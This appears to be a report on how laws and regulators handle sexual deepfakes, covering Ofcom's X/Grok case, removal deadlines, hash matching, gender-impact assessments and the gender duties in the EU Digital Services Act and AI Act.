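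In the latest change, on 14 October, Ofcom set aside the parts of its case about protecting children from pornography, without making a finding on them. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found pornography behind X's age gates that some unverified accounts could still open, and that X fixed this. Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. The investigation now concentrates on whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, protected people from it and dealt with complaints.

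By that update, nine months into its investigation, Ofcom had made no finding against X. If it believes X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company reply. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom planned another update before the end of 2026.

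Other authorities also opened cases. The European Commission started proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main platform law, and California's attorney general opened an investigation the same month. The UK Information Commissioner's Office began a data protection investigation on 3 February. French prosecutors, who already had a case against X, searched its Paris offices that month. Indonesia and Malaysia instead blocked Grok temporarily in January. A block works within days but also prevents every lawful use of the product, whereas a formal investigation has to establish which duty the company broke.

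### Five legal answers

Legislators have targeted the users who publish sexual deepfakes, the companies that sell the tools to make them, and the platforms that host them.

| Rule | What triggers it | Removal deadline | Penalty | Does it single out women? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive of 2024 | Making a sexual deepfake and publishing it, or threatening to, when certain conditions are met | None fixed | Prison; each country's maximum must be at least one year | In its title and aims, but the offence protects anyone |
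| EU nudifier ban | Offering or using an AI system for such images, or offering one without reasonable safeguards | None, since it regulates the tool | Up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover | No |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing the image; for platforms, a valid request from the victim | 48 hours | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; civil fines for platforms | No |
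| UK removal duty | A report of a non-consensual intimate image | 48 hours | Fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue | No |
| Danish likeness law, as proposed in 2025 | Sharing a realistic imitation of someone's looks or voice without consent | None fixed | Removal and compensation | No |

The EU directive on violence against women has the widest purpose, but its offence is fairly narrow. It applies only if the person who made the image also makes it accessible to the public, and the image is likely to cause serious harm. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it on his phone would not commit the offence, and showing it to one friend might not count either. EU countries have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law, and they may go further than it requires. The UK, which is outside the EU, already goes further, with an offence of creating such an image that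 took effect in February 2026.

The nudifier ban, an amendment to the EU AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers tools made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and general systems whose providers fail to take reasonable measures against such use. The second part matters most for a product like Grok, which has many other uses, and would let a regulator examine the model's provider directly, which Ofcom could not do. Much will depend on what counts as "reasonable". A filter that stops nine requests in ten might be impressive for an open research model but inadequate for a service that handles millions of requests a day.

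Regulators can't enforce the ban on a model someone has already downloaded, and the operator of a small nudifier website outside Europe may ignore a fine. Regulators would then have to rely on the app stores, hosts and payment companies described above.

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. It immediately made publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent a federal crime, but gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A valid request must be signed, identify the image and state in good faith that the person shown did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal requirements.

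The British duty has the same 48-hour limit, but platforms do not yet have detailed rules to follow. On 25 November 2026, Ofcom launched a consultation on how to implement the duty, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. In September, Ofcom (2026) had warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Brazil's decree allows platforms two hours.

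Denmark has proposed changing its copyright law so that people could demand the removal of any realistic imitation of their face, body or voice, with exceptions for satire and parody. A victim would not have to prove that an image is sexual or that it caused harm. The law would therefore also cover a fake advertisement with a footballer's voice. It would treat a sexual deepfake as a breach of the victim's right over her image rather than as sexual abuse, with a lighter penalty than a crime would carry.

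None of the five rules has been in force long enough to show whether it reduces abuse. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) describes the closest thing to evidence, a 2024 audit from before the rules applied, in which researchers reported AI-generated nude images on X. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright violations, but in three weeks it removed none of those reported as non-consensual sexual content.

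The difference very likely comes from the law, because an American platform can be liable for damages if it ignores a valid copyright notice. X evidently had the means to remove the pictures promptly. The audit covered only one platform at one point in time, but it strongly supports setting a deadline for platforms to act on reports of abuse and penalizing those that miss it.

Criminal penalties have a weaker record. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* reports that none of the perpetrators interviewed had faced legal consequences, and that victims who went to the police had received little help. People who agree to interviews are not typical of all perpetrators, and those in prison may be harder to recruit. Still, a two-year sentence won't deter someone who reasonably expects never to be charged.

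A removal deadline starts only when somebody reports an image, and many victims never do. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, 30.9 percent of victims of intimate-image abuse had told no one. A deadline also does little about the first hours, when a picture may spread through an entire school.

### How hash matching works

A victim who gets one copy removed may find another the next day. Hash matching is meant to stop this. A hash is a short string of numbers that software calculates from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which change little when the picture changes little.

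PDQ, a widely used perceptual hash that Meta developed, turns every picture into 256 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their hashes differ. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 positions, since each digit agrees by chance half the time. A resized copy might differ in only ten. If the platform counts two pictures as a match when they differ in up to about 30 positions, it will catch the copy and almost never match unrelated pictures.

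StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, applies hash matching to intimate images of adults, including fakes. The victim selects the picture on her phone, which calculates the hash. Only the hash goes to the participating companies, which compare it with the pictures on their services, so no stranger has to look at the image. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service for people who were under 18 in the picture.

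Hash matching works well for a private photograph that a former partner keeps posting, but less well for deepfakes. The victim needs a copy of the image, and she may only have heard about it. Heavy editing can change the hash too much for a match. More importantly, a generator can make a new picture of the same woman, with a new hash, in seconds. During the 11 days of the Grok study, hash matching might have stopped people from reposting a known picture, but it could not have recognised millions of new ones.

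Hash matching also works only on services that take part and can see what users send, which excludes end-to-end encrypted messages unless the check takes place on the user's phone. A hash does not record whether the person pictured consented. If an adult performer has willingly put a picture online and somebody else submits its hash, the software will match it just as reliably as a picture shared without consent.

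### False removal requests

The main objection to removal deadlines is that they can lead platforms to remove lawful material. Before the Take It Down Act passed, digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would use it against lawful material, including adult work, journalism and political criticism. The act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but a platform that keeps an unlawful image risks a fine, so a cautious platform will remove almost any image reported to it. The act doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal to the person who posted the image.

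Copyright law shows that the concern is realistic. In a 2016 study of American copyright notices, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found that about 4 percent targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity in some way. These rates may not carry over to deepfakes, because most of the notices came from automated bulk-sending systems, which deepfake victims don't use.

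Intimate images are also easier to judge in one respect. A reviewer asked to remove a post criticising a mayor can see at once that it contains no naked person and reject the request. The hard cases are real sexual images where only consent is in dispute, and satire or news reports that show part of a deepfake. In these cases, wrongly leaving a picture up can do more harm than wrongly removing it, because a lawful picture can be restored after a week, but an abusive one may have spread to thousands of phones by then. Removing journalism for a week can do more harm than removing other lawful material, especially just before an election.

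A sensible rule would require the platform to hide a plausibly sexual image at once, tell the uploader, and let them appeal to a human reviewer within a few days. The platform should not give the victim's contact details to the uploader, who may be the abuser. Platforms could also publish how many removals they reverse and suspend people who repeatedly send false requests. Ofcom could include such safeguards in the British rules before platforms have to follow them. In the United States, a platform can offer an appeal voluntarily, although the act gives it little reason to pay for one.

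## How a gender-impact assessment works

A gender-impact assessment is a structured study of how a policy, law or product would affect women, men and gender-diverse people, and it ends with proposed changes. It should be finished before the decision is made, while changes are still easy to make. Most of the rules on sexual deepfakes, by contrast, take effect only after somebody has made or reported a picture.

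### Dutch origins

In the early 1990s the Netherlands developed one of the first such assessments, known by its Dutch initials, EER. Mieke Verloo and Conny Roggeband modelled it on the environmental impact assessments that governments already carried out. In *Gender Mainstreaming*, a report for the Council of Europe, Verloo (1999) wrote that a few other countries had designed similar assessments but only the Dutch had used theirs.

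An evaluation of the first seven assessments found that the instrument was good. But no procedure guaranteed that ministries would use it, and they tended to use it late, so it rarely influenced policy. Verloo, who had reason to want the tool to succeed, called it "still more a promise" than a reality. Roggeband and Verloo (2006), in *Evaluating gender impact assessment in the Netherlands (1994-2004)*, later sought political explanations for its mixed record, including the networks its supporters built and how they presented it.

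Gender-impact assessments spread after the 1995 United Nations conference on women in Beijing, which promoted gender mainstreaming, the policy of considering effects on gender equality in every area and at every stage of government work. The European Commission adopted mainstreaming in 1996 and wrote its own guide to the assessments, drawing heavily on Verloo's work. According to Taffoni, in *Gender Impact Assessment*, the law in Catalonia has required the government to consider gender in all its legislation since 2010, but many governments remain reluctant to use the assessments.

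Mainstreaming could also backfire. Verloo reported that the growing attention to it had led some Dutch local authorities to abolish their equality offices.

### The five steps, applied to a location-sharing feature

*Gender Impact Assessment* (2017), a toolkit from the European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency, divides the work into five steps. Countries differ in who carries them out. In Sweden and Finland, the civil servants who draft a policy also assess it. They know the subject but may know little about gender. In Catalonia, a central equality body does the assessment, which brings in expertise but can leave the drafters feeling that they aren't responsible for the results. Austria includes gender in a broader impact assessment, where it can be overlooked among economic and environmental questions. The institute recommends that gender experts and subject experts work together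 throughout.

The toolkit is for laws and government programmes, but a company can follow the same steps. The company and numbers in the following example are invented. A company that runs a messaging app plans to let users share their live location with a contact until they turn sharing off. A product manager leads the assessment, with a data researcher and an outside specialist on domestic abuse.

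The team first defines the feature's purpose. It starts from the product plan and asks what problem the feature should solve and how it relates to gender equality. The product manager writes that the feature should help people meet and get home safely, and the team can then check the feature against this purpose. A vague or self-serving purpose would undermine the rest of the assessment. If the aim were "more daily use", for example, a man who checked his girlfriend's location 40 times a day would count as a success.

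Next, the team decides whether gender is relevant. The institute sets two conditions: the measure must affect people, directly or indirectly, and change their access to or control over resources, which include security, mobility and time as well as money. The location feature meets both. If it did not, the team could stop after writing down why. That makes this the easiest step to abuse, because a team in a hurry can declare a feature neutral by arguing that it works the same way for everyone.

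The third step, the analysis, takes the most work. The team must describe the situation of women and men now, how it would develop without the feature, and what the feature would change. The researcher surveys 10,000 women and 10,000 men, and then gives them the feature for three months. Of the 4,000 women who use it to share their journey home, 3,000 were already doing this by text message or with another app. Without the earlier survey, the company would have credited the feature for all 4,000 women sharing their journeys.

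| Out of 10,000 women and 10,000 men | Before the feature | Sharing until switched off | Sharing that ends after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who share their journey home | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,900 |
| Men who share their journey home | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,950 |
| Women whom somebody pressures to share their location | 100 | 240 | 130 |
| Men whom somebody pressures to share their location | 50 | 100 | 60 |

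Missing data can ruin this step. Without data on users' gender, the team would know only that 1.7 percent of people in the pilot came under pressure, not that the figure was 2.4 percent for women and 1 percent for men. Only 60 non-binary people take part in the survey, too few for useful percentages, so the team interviews some of them. The specialist also interviews 12 women who have left abusive partners. Several report a problem that the usage data would not have revealed: when they switched off a similar app, it alerted their partner, who then demanded an explanation.

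In the fourth step, the team weighs the effects. The institute's criteria are the participation of women and men, their access to and control over resources, and the effect on social norms. Participation looks fine, since women make up 55 percent of the people who switch the feature on and the guideline is at least 40 percent for each sex. The effects on the other two criteria are more worrying. The feature helps an extra 1,000 women and 1,000 men share their journey home, but it puts an extra 140 women and 50 men under pressure, and it could make constant tracking a normal test of trust between partners.

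The criteria include no rule for weighing these effects against each other, and a team that wants to launch can easily add them up to a "positive" result. But being tracked by a violent partner is much worse than having to send a text message, so the team shouldn't simply subtract 140 from 1,000. It rates the effect on safety as mixed and looks for a design that keeps most of the benefit.

In the last step, the team uses the findings to propose changes. It suggests that sharing should end after two hours unless the user renews it, and that switching it off should look the same to the other person as a lost signal. A second pilot of the same size, shown in the last column, tests both changes. The number of extra women under pressure falls from 140 to 30 and the number of extra men from 50 to 10, while the feature still provides at least 90 percent of the added benefit for each sex. A controlling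 partner can still demand that a woman renew sharing every two hours, which may be why the number of women under pressure stays above its original level.

The report needs to name a measure to check later and a person who must act on the result. The team will repeat the survey six months after launch, and the head of product has agreed in advance to remove the renewal option if more than 1.5 percent of women or of men report pressure. Without such an agreement, the proposals could be ignored. An abusability test like the one on friend suggestions would have shown how a partner could misuse the feature, but not how its benefits and harms were divided between women and men.

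### Where governments made assessments compulsory

The Australian state of Victoria publishes unusually detailed information about its gender-impact assessments. Its Gender Equality Act 2020 took effect in March 2021 and covers around 300 public bodies, including councils and universities, according to the Commission for Gender Equality in the Public Sector's *Impact report 2024–25* (2025). These bodies must assess any new or revised policy, programme or service that has a direct and significant effect on the public.

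In 2023 these bodies reported more than 1,500 assessments, an average of about five per body, and 75 percent of the assessments led directly to actions that promote gender equality. These figures come from *Submission to the Review of the Gender Equality Act 2020 (Vic)* by Vincent (2025), the state's first gender equality commissioner. But 56 bodies reported no assessments, and 31 percent failed to show that they had met the duty, even though Vincent had deliberately set a low standard for the first round.

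The 75 percent figure is hard to interpret because the bodies have to report what they did but not what problems they found. When asked what it had done after assessing an outreach programme, one public health body answered only that the programme "was designed to be accessible to everyone". An organisation could also reach a high percentage by assessing only the policies it already planned to improve.

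South Korea carries out far more assessments. It ran trials in 2004, according to the Government of the Republic of Korea, and since March 2012 a separate law has required national and local authorities to assess their policies (Park, 2016). In 2021, 306 institutions assessed 30,659 laws and projects, drew up 8,716 improvement plans and completed 4,566 of them, according to Asia Economy's *Allowing Prenatal Maternity Leave for Pregnant Female Workers*. If each plan came from a different assessment, 28 percent of assessments led to a plan and 15 percent to a completed change. In 2020, Asia Economy reported 29,906 assessments and 3,811 completed improvements, or 13 percent.

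These shares are much lower than Victoria's, but that doesn't make the Korean system worse. Korean officials assess a lot of routine business that a Victorian council might skip, so many of the 30,659 measures may have needed no change.

Large and small changes also count equally in the totals. Lee, a reporter for Asia Economy, described recommendations for an emergency transport system for soldiers with high-risk pregnancies and for privacy screens between the urinals in kindergarten boys' toilets. The city of Paju assessed 125 policies in 2024. After finding that few men used a counselling centre for older people, it asked men what they wanted and started a health programme for men's diseases, according to Asia Economy's *Paju City Receives Prime Minister's Commendation as Outstanding Institution*. The privacy screens and the men's health programme help answer the complaint that these assessments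 are only for women.

*Rapid growth, what's next for gender mainstreaming*, a less favourable study based on interviews with 16 Korean officials, found that the system had expanded surprisingly quickly but that its influence on policy remained "quite uncertain", partly because male decision-makers gave gender a low priority. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how often this happens, but they can reveal problems that a count of completed forms would miss.

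Canada's version is Gender-based Analysis Plus, where the "plus" stands for other traits such as race, age and disability. In 2009 the country's independent Auditor General examined 68 initiatives and found that gender analysis had clearly influenced the design of only four. A follow-up in 2022 found that long-standing gaps in data and staff capacity remained, and that the government still did not know whether the analyses were leading to better results. Auditors looked for evidence in the files instead of asking departments to rate themselves, which probably explains part of the contrast with Victoria's 75 percent.

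There is little evidence anywhere on the outcomes of gender-impact assessments. An independent review of the Victorian law, tabled in parliament in August 2026, concluded that the law was contributing effectively to gender equality, according to the Victorian Government's *Government response to the 4-year Statutory Review of the Gender Equality Act*. But the law also requires public bodies to audit their workforces and plan improvements, and most of the measured results concern those duties. In 2026 the Commission for Gender Equality in the Public Sector reported that workplace equality had progressed in some areas and stalled in others. Neither finding shows whether, for example, a redesigned bus service helped the women who use it.

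Compulsory systems produce large numbers of assessments, and some of these change policies. We mostly don't know whether the changes improve people's lives. A government could find out by randomly choosing which of its smaller programmes get a full assessment and later comparing how well the two groups of programmes serve women and men.

### Why assessments fail

The oldest problem is that assessments start too late, when a minister has already announced the policy and officials are reluctant to reopen it. From 1994 Sweden tried to avoid this by including the duty to assess gender impact in the instructions that government committees receive before they start work. This helped only partly. A follow-up study cited by Verloo found thorough information on gender effects in one third of the committees' reports.

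Sweden also ordered its statistics office to split official figures by sex so that officials would have the data to analyse. Paju has revised its forms for the same reason. The European Institute for Gender Equality wants any figures that are still missing to be noted in the report, which shows what data to collect next.

The expertise needed for an assessment can be hard to find. The Action for Gender Equality Partnership's *Gender Impact Assessment Report* (2022) found that Victorian bodies lacked money, time and access to specialists. Some Swedish ministries employed a temporary "flying gender expert". Two Victorian councils built apps that lead staff through the steps of an assessment and send the result for approval. The apps may help people who know roughly what they are looking for, but a road engineer using one would still have to find out elsewhere which groups of women to consult.

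Small organisations can find the process difficult, but simplifying it has risks. Consultants heard from about 44 percent of councils and 30 percent of hospitals in rural and regional Victoria, according to the Commission for Gender Equality in the Public Sector's *New report* (2025). The Commission found that many of the difficulties concerned complicated procedures and guidance that did not fit small organisations. But the Dutch foreign aid ministry had already tried a quick checklist, with targets for how many projects its staff should score, and Verloo judged the criteria so vague that the answers had no value. She preferred to start with a few proper assessments and raise the number each year, which would probably suit a small rural hospital better.

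Even a good assessment may be unenforceable, because the assessor can usually recommend a change but not block the decision. Victoria's commissioner can take a public body to a tribunal for breaking the law, but had taken no formal enforcement action by August 2025. Since 2024, the state has tied assessments to its budget, and the treasurer can request one on financial matters, according to the Victorian Government's *Gender Equality Budget Statement*. A ministry is likely to take a request more seriously when it comes from the person who controls its money, but the treasurer does not have to make one.

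Assessments easily become box-ticking when outsiders can't read them. In the 1990s Ireland required a gender-impact statement for every policy proposal but circulated the statements only among ministers' offices. Victoria publishes its public bodies' reports, and the Commission for Gender Equality in the Public Sector's *Step 1* tells those bodies to list an assessment only if it is clear what changed, or that nothing will. Vincent wants the law to also require them to disclose the effects they found. This reform would cost little and is probably the most useful one, because readers could then compare the problems a body found with its response. Bodies would also find it embarrassing to report no problems year after year.

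### What a bias audit leaves out

A bias audit of an AI model is narrower than a gender-impact assessment because it tests only whether the model's outputs differ by gender, but it usually provides better evidence. For example, a council could use Rickman's paired test of care notes to help choose between two models.

Impact assessors would also ask whether a manager should decide on someone's care from a summary, and who could correct a mistake. A companion chatbot shows the difference between an audit and an impact assessment even more clearly. It might answer women and men with the same warmth and pass every audit, even though a controlling partner could pick up the phone and read months of private conversations. Auditors would not ask whether the company should keep those conversations or offer the chatbot to 13-year-olds. The location feature in the example above has no model whose answers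 an auditor could compare.

Assessments have the opposite weakness. They rely on forecasts and judgement, and a team could discuss a recruitment tool for weeks without noticing that it favours one sex by two percentage points. An organisation needs both for any system that uses a model to make decisions about people.

Canada's federal rules on automated decisions, in force since 2019, require tests for unintended bias. For systems above a certain level of risk, departments must also carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus and name the measures they will take against the risks they find, as Vijeyarasa explains in *Regulating artificial intelligence against gender bias* (The Policymaker, 2023). The rules apply to government bodies but not to private companies using the same software.

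### Scoring laws

Vijeyarasa, an Australian legal scholar, also created the Gender Legislative Index, which rates laws instead of proposals or products. According to UTS, the Sydney university where Vijeyarasa works, human evaluators compare a law's provisions with seven criteria drawn from the recommendations of the UN committee on discrimination against women. They classify each provision as regressive, blind, neutral, responsive or inconclusive, then give the law an overall score.

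The final score comes from a decision tree, a simple machine-learning model that works through a series of questions. It compares the evaluators' answers with those for every other law in the index, whatever its country or subject. Vijeyarasa had used the index on 134 laws in four countries, in areas such as tax, labour, family law and gender-based violence. The index also informed a successful 2022 motion to set up a gender equality committee in Tasmania's parliament.

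Consistent scoring lets readers compare, for example, two countries' tax laws, which is difficult with separate written assessments. The university says the algorithm reduces human bias. It may offset a single evaluator's quirks, but if most evaluators overlooked the same problem, a model trained on their answers would miss it too.

The index is also limited to what a law says. A well-drafted law that nobody enforces could score higher than a poorly drafted one that works, and a high score doesn't mean that women's lives improved. Laws against sexual deepfakes would fit under gender-based violence, but rules for recommender systems fit none of the seven areas of law the index covers.

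## Duties to assess and prevent harm to women in platform and AI law

The compulsory assessments in Victoria, South Korea and Canada apply to public bodies, but private companies run most online services and AI systems. Only a few countries require those companies to study how their products could harm women. The rules differ in who must do the study, whether an outsider checks it and what happens if it is poor.

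### Where the law stood in 2023

Vijeyarasa compared AI laws and bills around the world in December 2023 and found that most of them dealt with harm to women inadequately or not at all. Japan relied on existing laws and trusted designers to act responsibly. China had rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms, but none specific to gender. Australia had voluntary principles. In the United States, President Biden had just ordered federal agencies to assess the risks of AI systems before using them.

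The EU, Canada and Brazil looked more promising. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to prioritise reports of illegal content from expert organisations called "trusted flaggers", which Vijeyarasa thought would help women targeted by sexual deepfakes. Canada was considering a bill on private companies' AI that would have restricted "biased output" but allowed measures that reduce a group's disadvantage, such as a bank reserving a share of its loans for women.

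The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, and President Trump revoked Biden's order the same month. Six EU countries still had no trusted flaggers in March 2026, according to *The EU must mainstream gender in AI policy* (Henkemeier and Goodger, 2026), a commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. But the EU has started to enforce its platform law, and Britain and Brazil have issued rules specifically about the abuse of women online.

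### The yearly assessment for large platforms

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks, including gender-based violence. A service is very large if at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it each month.

The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators and works with the European Commission, explains that a company must identify and analyse the risks that arise from its service's design, its algorithms and the way people use it. The company must do this once a year and before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, with regard for other rights such as freedom of expression.

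An independent auditor checks the company's work. The company sends the assessment and the audit to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is based, and publishes both. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

This is narrower than a gender-impact assessment, because the company looks only for harm and does not have to compare women with men. A platform could describe its measures against stalking at length without finding out whether women are stalked more often, or whether the measures work equally well for both sexes.

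The law's preamble adds that companies should use the best available evidence and test their assumptions with the groups most affected. A preamble guides how courts read a law but does not create a duty by itself, which may be one reason companies have paid little attention to this advice.

### What the companies wrote

The first assessments by three pornography platforms, published in July 2025, are a good test of the duty to assess harm to women, because secretly filmed or stolen sexual images are an obvious risk for such sites. In *How Pornographic Platforms Address Gender-Based Violence Under the DSA*, Seck and Klotsonis (2025) reviewed the assessments for the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office and found that only one acknowledged that gender-based violence affects victims' fundamental rights. Stripchat assessed risks to its own reputation and liability, although the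 law requires platforms to assess risks to other people.

Aylo, which owns Pornhub, weighed severe harm to a few victims against slight harm to many viewers. In a hypothetical case, a man uploads a secret recording of his former partner, and 9,999 people watch it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the harm to her is 10 and the harm to each viewer is 0. The average across all 10,000 people is 0.001, which makes the risk look negligible, and the average falls further as more people watch. Aylo's actual calculation may differ, but any method that lets unharmed viewers dilute the harm to a victim has this flaw. Rating severity for victims alone, and then estimating how many there are, would avoid it.

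The platforms also tended to discuss non-consensual images under headings such as illegal content, rather than as gender-based violence. The heading matters because it can change how serious a company considers the harm to be. Meta, for example, considers effects on mental and physical health across all its risk categories, and gives some risks higher scores as a result.

*Very large largely silent* (2026), a journal article on the same three companies, agrees that they underestimate technology-facilitated violence against women. It also counts the removal of consensual sexual material as a risk and criticises the companies for leaving performers out of their decisions. Both risks affect performers, since some are victims of stolen or coerced recordings and others lose income when a filter removes their lawful work.

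Reviewers of social media companies' reports have similar complaints. The *Policy Paper on the Digital Services Act and digital gender-based violence* (2026), from the German federation of women's counselling centres Frauen gegen Gewalt (bff), concludes that platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat systematically play down digital gender-based violence, and that abuse by partners and acquaintances remains invisible. The full paper, *Plattformregulierung muss Gewaltschutz priorisieren*, uses reports that it dates to 2023, when companies had little experience with such reporting.

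The reports do not seem to have improved much with experience. ECNL (2026), a European organisation that works on civil society law, compared three years of reports, each more than 100 pages long. It found that they became better organised and easier to read, but their content did not meaningfully improve. ECNL looked at fundamental rights in general, so its finding doesn't rule out progress on gender-based violence.

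Most of these reviewers campaign for stricter rules. All of them worked from published versions, from which companies may remove confidential information, so a missing figure does not prove that the company never collected it. But Seck and Klotsonis found no verifiable data on how many users encounter gender-based violence or whether the safety tools reduce it. Without such data, outsiders cannot tell whether an assessment is thorough.

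The Board's own overview is of limited help to companies that want to improve. *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge, 2026) reports that the overview explains how recommender systems that reward engagement can amplify misogyny, and gives examples of countermeasures, such as special training for moderators. But the Board deliberately doesn't say which measures work best. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first overview, from 2025, for covering only risks that had already materialised, although the law also covers foreseeable ones.

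### The assessment X did not publish

Grok's image editor is the clearest case of a foreseeable risk. Nudifiers, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, had existed for years when X let its users edit anyone's picture with one click. An ordinary test of how the editor could be abused would have started with a man who wants to make a fake nude of a woman he knows.

The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, including gender-based violence, and whether X sent the Commission a separate assessment before adding Grok's features to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

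Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three yearly risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined how the companies and their software fit together and concluded that X should have assessed Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system, although X could argue that Grok is a separate product that falls outside its assessment.

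The argument matters beyond X because a company that can decide for itself which features belong to its platform can leave the most dangerous ones out of the report. A clear ruling from the Commission would close this gap for all companies.

A better report might still not have stopped the feature. Vergnolle believes Grok's safeguards were deliberately left out for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and cites internal documents that put its safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. A company that has made that choice will not reverse it because it has to write a report, but it may if ignoring the findings is expensive. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not decided whether X would have to pay anything.

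### When a poor assessment has consequences

In a case about illegal products, the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. Sarah K (2026) explains in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not examined whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products. The Commission also called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", in a preliminary finding that Meta can still contest. These cases suggest that a platform must use outside evidence and assess the risks of its own service.

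A report that describes gender-based violence only in general terms could fail the same test. But by July 2026 the Commission had applied the law to gender-based violence only in the Grok case, according to Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge. Its cases against pornography platforms are mainly about keeping minors out, although the reviews above found the platforms' treatment of violence against women just as weak.

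Cases about platform design could also help women indirectly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations. A similar effect brings misogynistic videos to young men who did not look for them. However, the finding does not address misogyny, and TikTok might fix the effect for other subjects first.

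The Commission has promised further measures in its Gender Equality Strategy for 2026 to 2030, including guidelines on how platforms should reduce gender-based violence. The guidelines would give auditors something concrete to check, and companies would find it harder to defend a vague report once the Commission had described what a good one contains.

### Sites too small for the duty

Much of the abuse takes place on services that never have to write an assessment. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, October 2026) reports a search for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures and similar material. The search linked 50 members to such material. Of these, 46 were women, which is about one in six of the Parliament's women members.

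In that figure, "linked" covers much more than fake images. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, which is about 3 percent of the women in the parliament. Another 22 members appeared on pages that showed their biography or portrait next to a link to a nudifier. Many of the other results were search entries for pages whose content had disappeared or may never have existed.

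Small websites fall outside Article 34, and many operate from outside Europe. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to have duties of their own. Existing law can already help, because it requires Google to assess the risks of its search engine, which the researchers used to find these pages. Google could stop showing the pages even if no regulator can reach the people who run them.

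Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge describe Telegram as a place where abusers coordinate and share images taken from other services, but it does not fit neatly into the law's definition of a platform. They had the same concern about ChatGPT in July. The Commission has since added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of very large services, bringing the total to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

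### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act sets out an assessment for organisations that use high-risk AI systems, which are systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing. Before first using one, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how those affected can complain.

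The organisation then sends the results to a national authority, which does not have to approve them. Under the act, each country sets its own penalties for skipping the assessment. The duty was meant to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed the rules for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

Article 27 does not mention gender, so a city that plans to use software to assess welfare claims could list women among the affected groups or list only "applicants".

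The assessment duty also applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Other private employers that screen job applicants with AI do not have to do the assessment, although the act treats recruitment as high-risk and hiring software has produced some of the best-known cases of gender bias. The software's developer has to manage its risks and check its training data for bias, but may know little about how a particular employer will use it.

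### Karagianni's proposals

In *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act through a Gender Lens*, a paper for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, Karagianni (2025) reviews the act article by article and proposes how it could take gender into account.

| Article | What it deals with | What Karagianni wants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Banned uses of AI | Add gender to the traits that software may not infer from people's bodies |
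| 6 | Which systems are high-risk, and the common rules for them | Take account of how gender combines with race, class and other traits, and of differences between countries |
| 40 | Technical standards | Require bias audits and diverse data, and involve women of colour and other marginalised groups in writing the standards |
| 43 | Checks before a product goes on sale | Look for subtle bias as well as overt discrimination, with diverse teams and independent oversight |
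| 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Add a gender-impact assessment |

The proposal on technical standards could have the widest effect. A company that follows the official European standards can presume that its product complies with the law, so including a test for gender bias in those standards would reach almost every developer of a high-risk system. The standards could also specify a method, such as the paired tests described earlier. But women's groups usually lack the staff that large companies have to attend years of committee meetings, and Karagianni warns that their involvement could become token.

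Independent oversight would also fill a gap, because the developers of most high-risk systems check their own products before sale. Article 5 already bans software that infers traits such as race or sexual orientation from biometric data. Adding gender to the ban would prevent a shop from using cameras to guess its customers' sex, and would protect transgender people from software that misgenders them. Unless it had exceptions, it could also stop researchers from using such software to count women and men in a large set of images.

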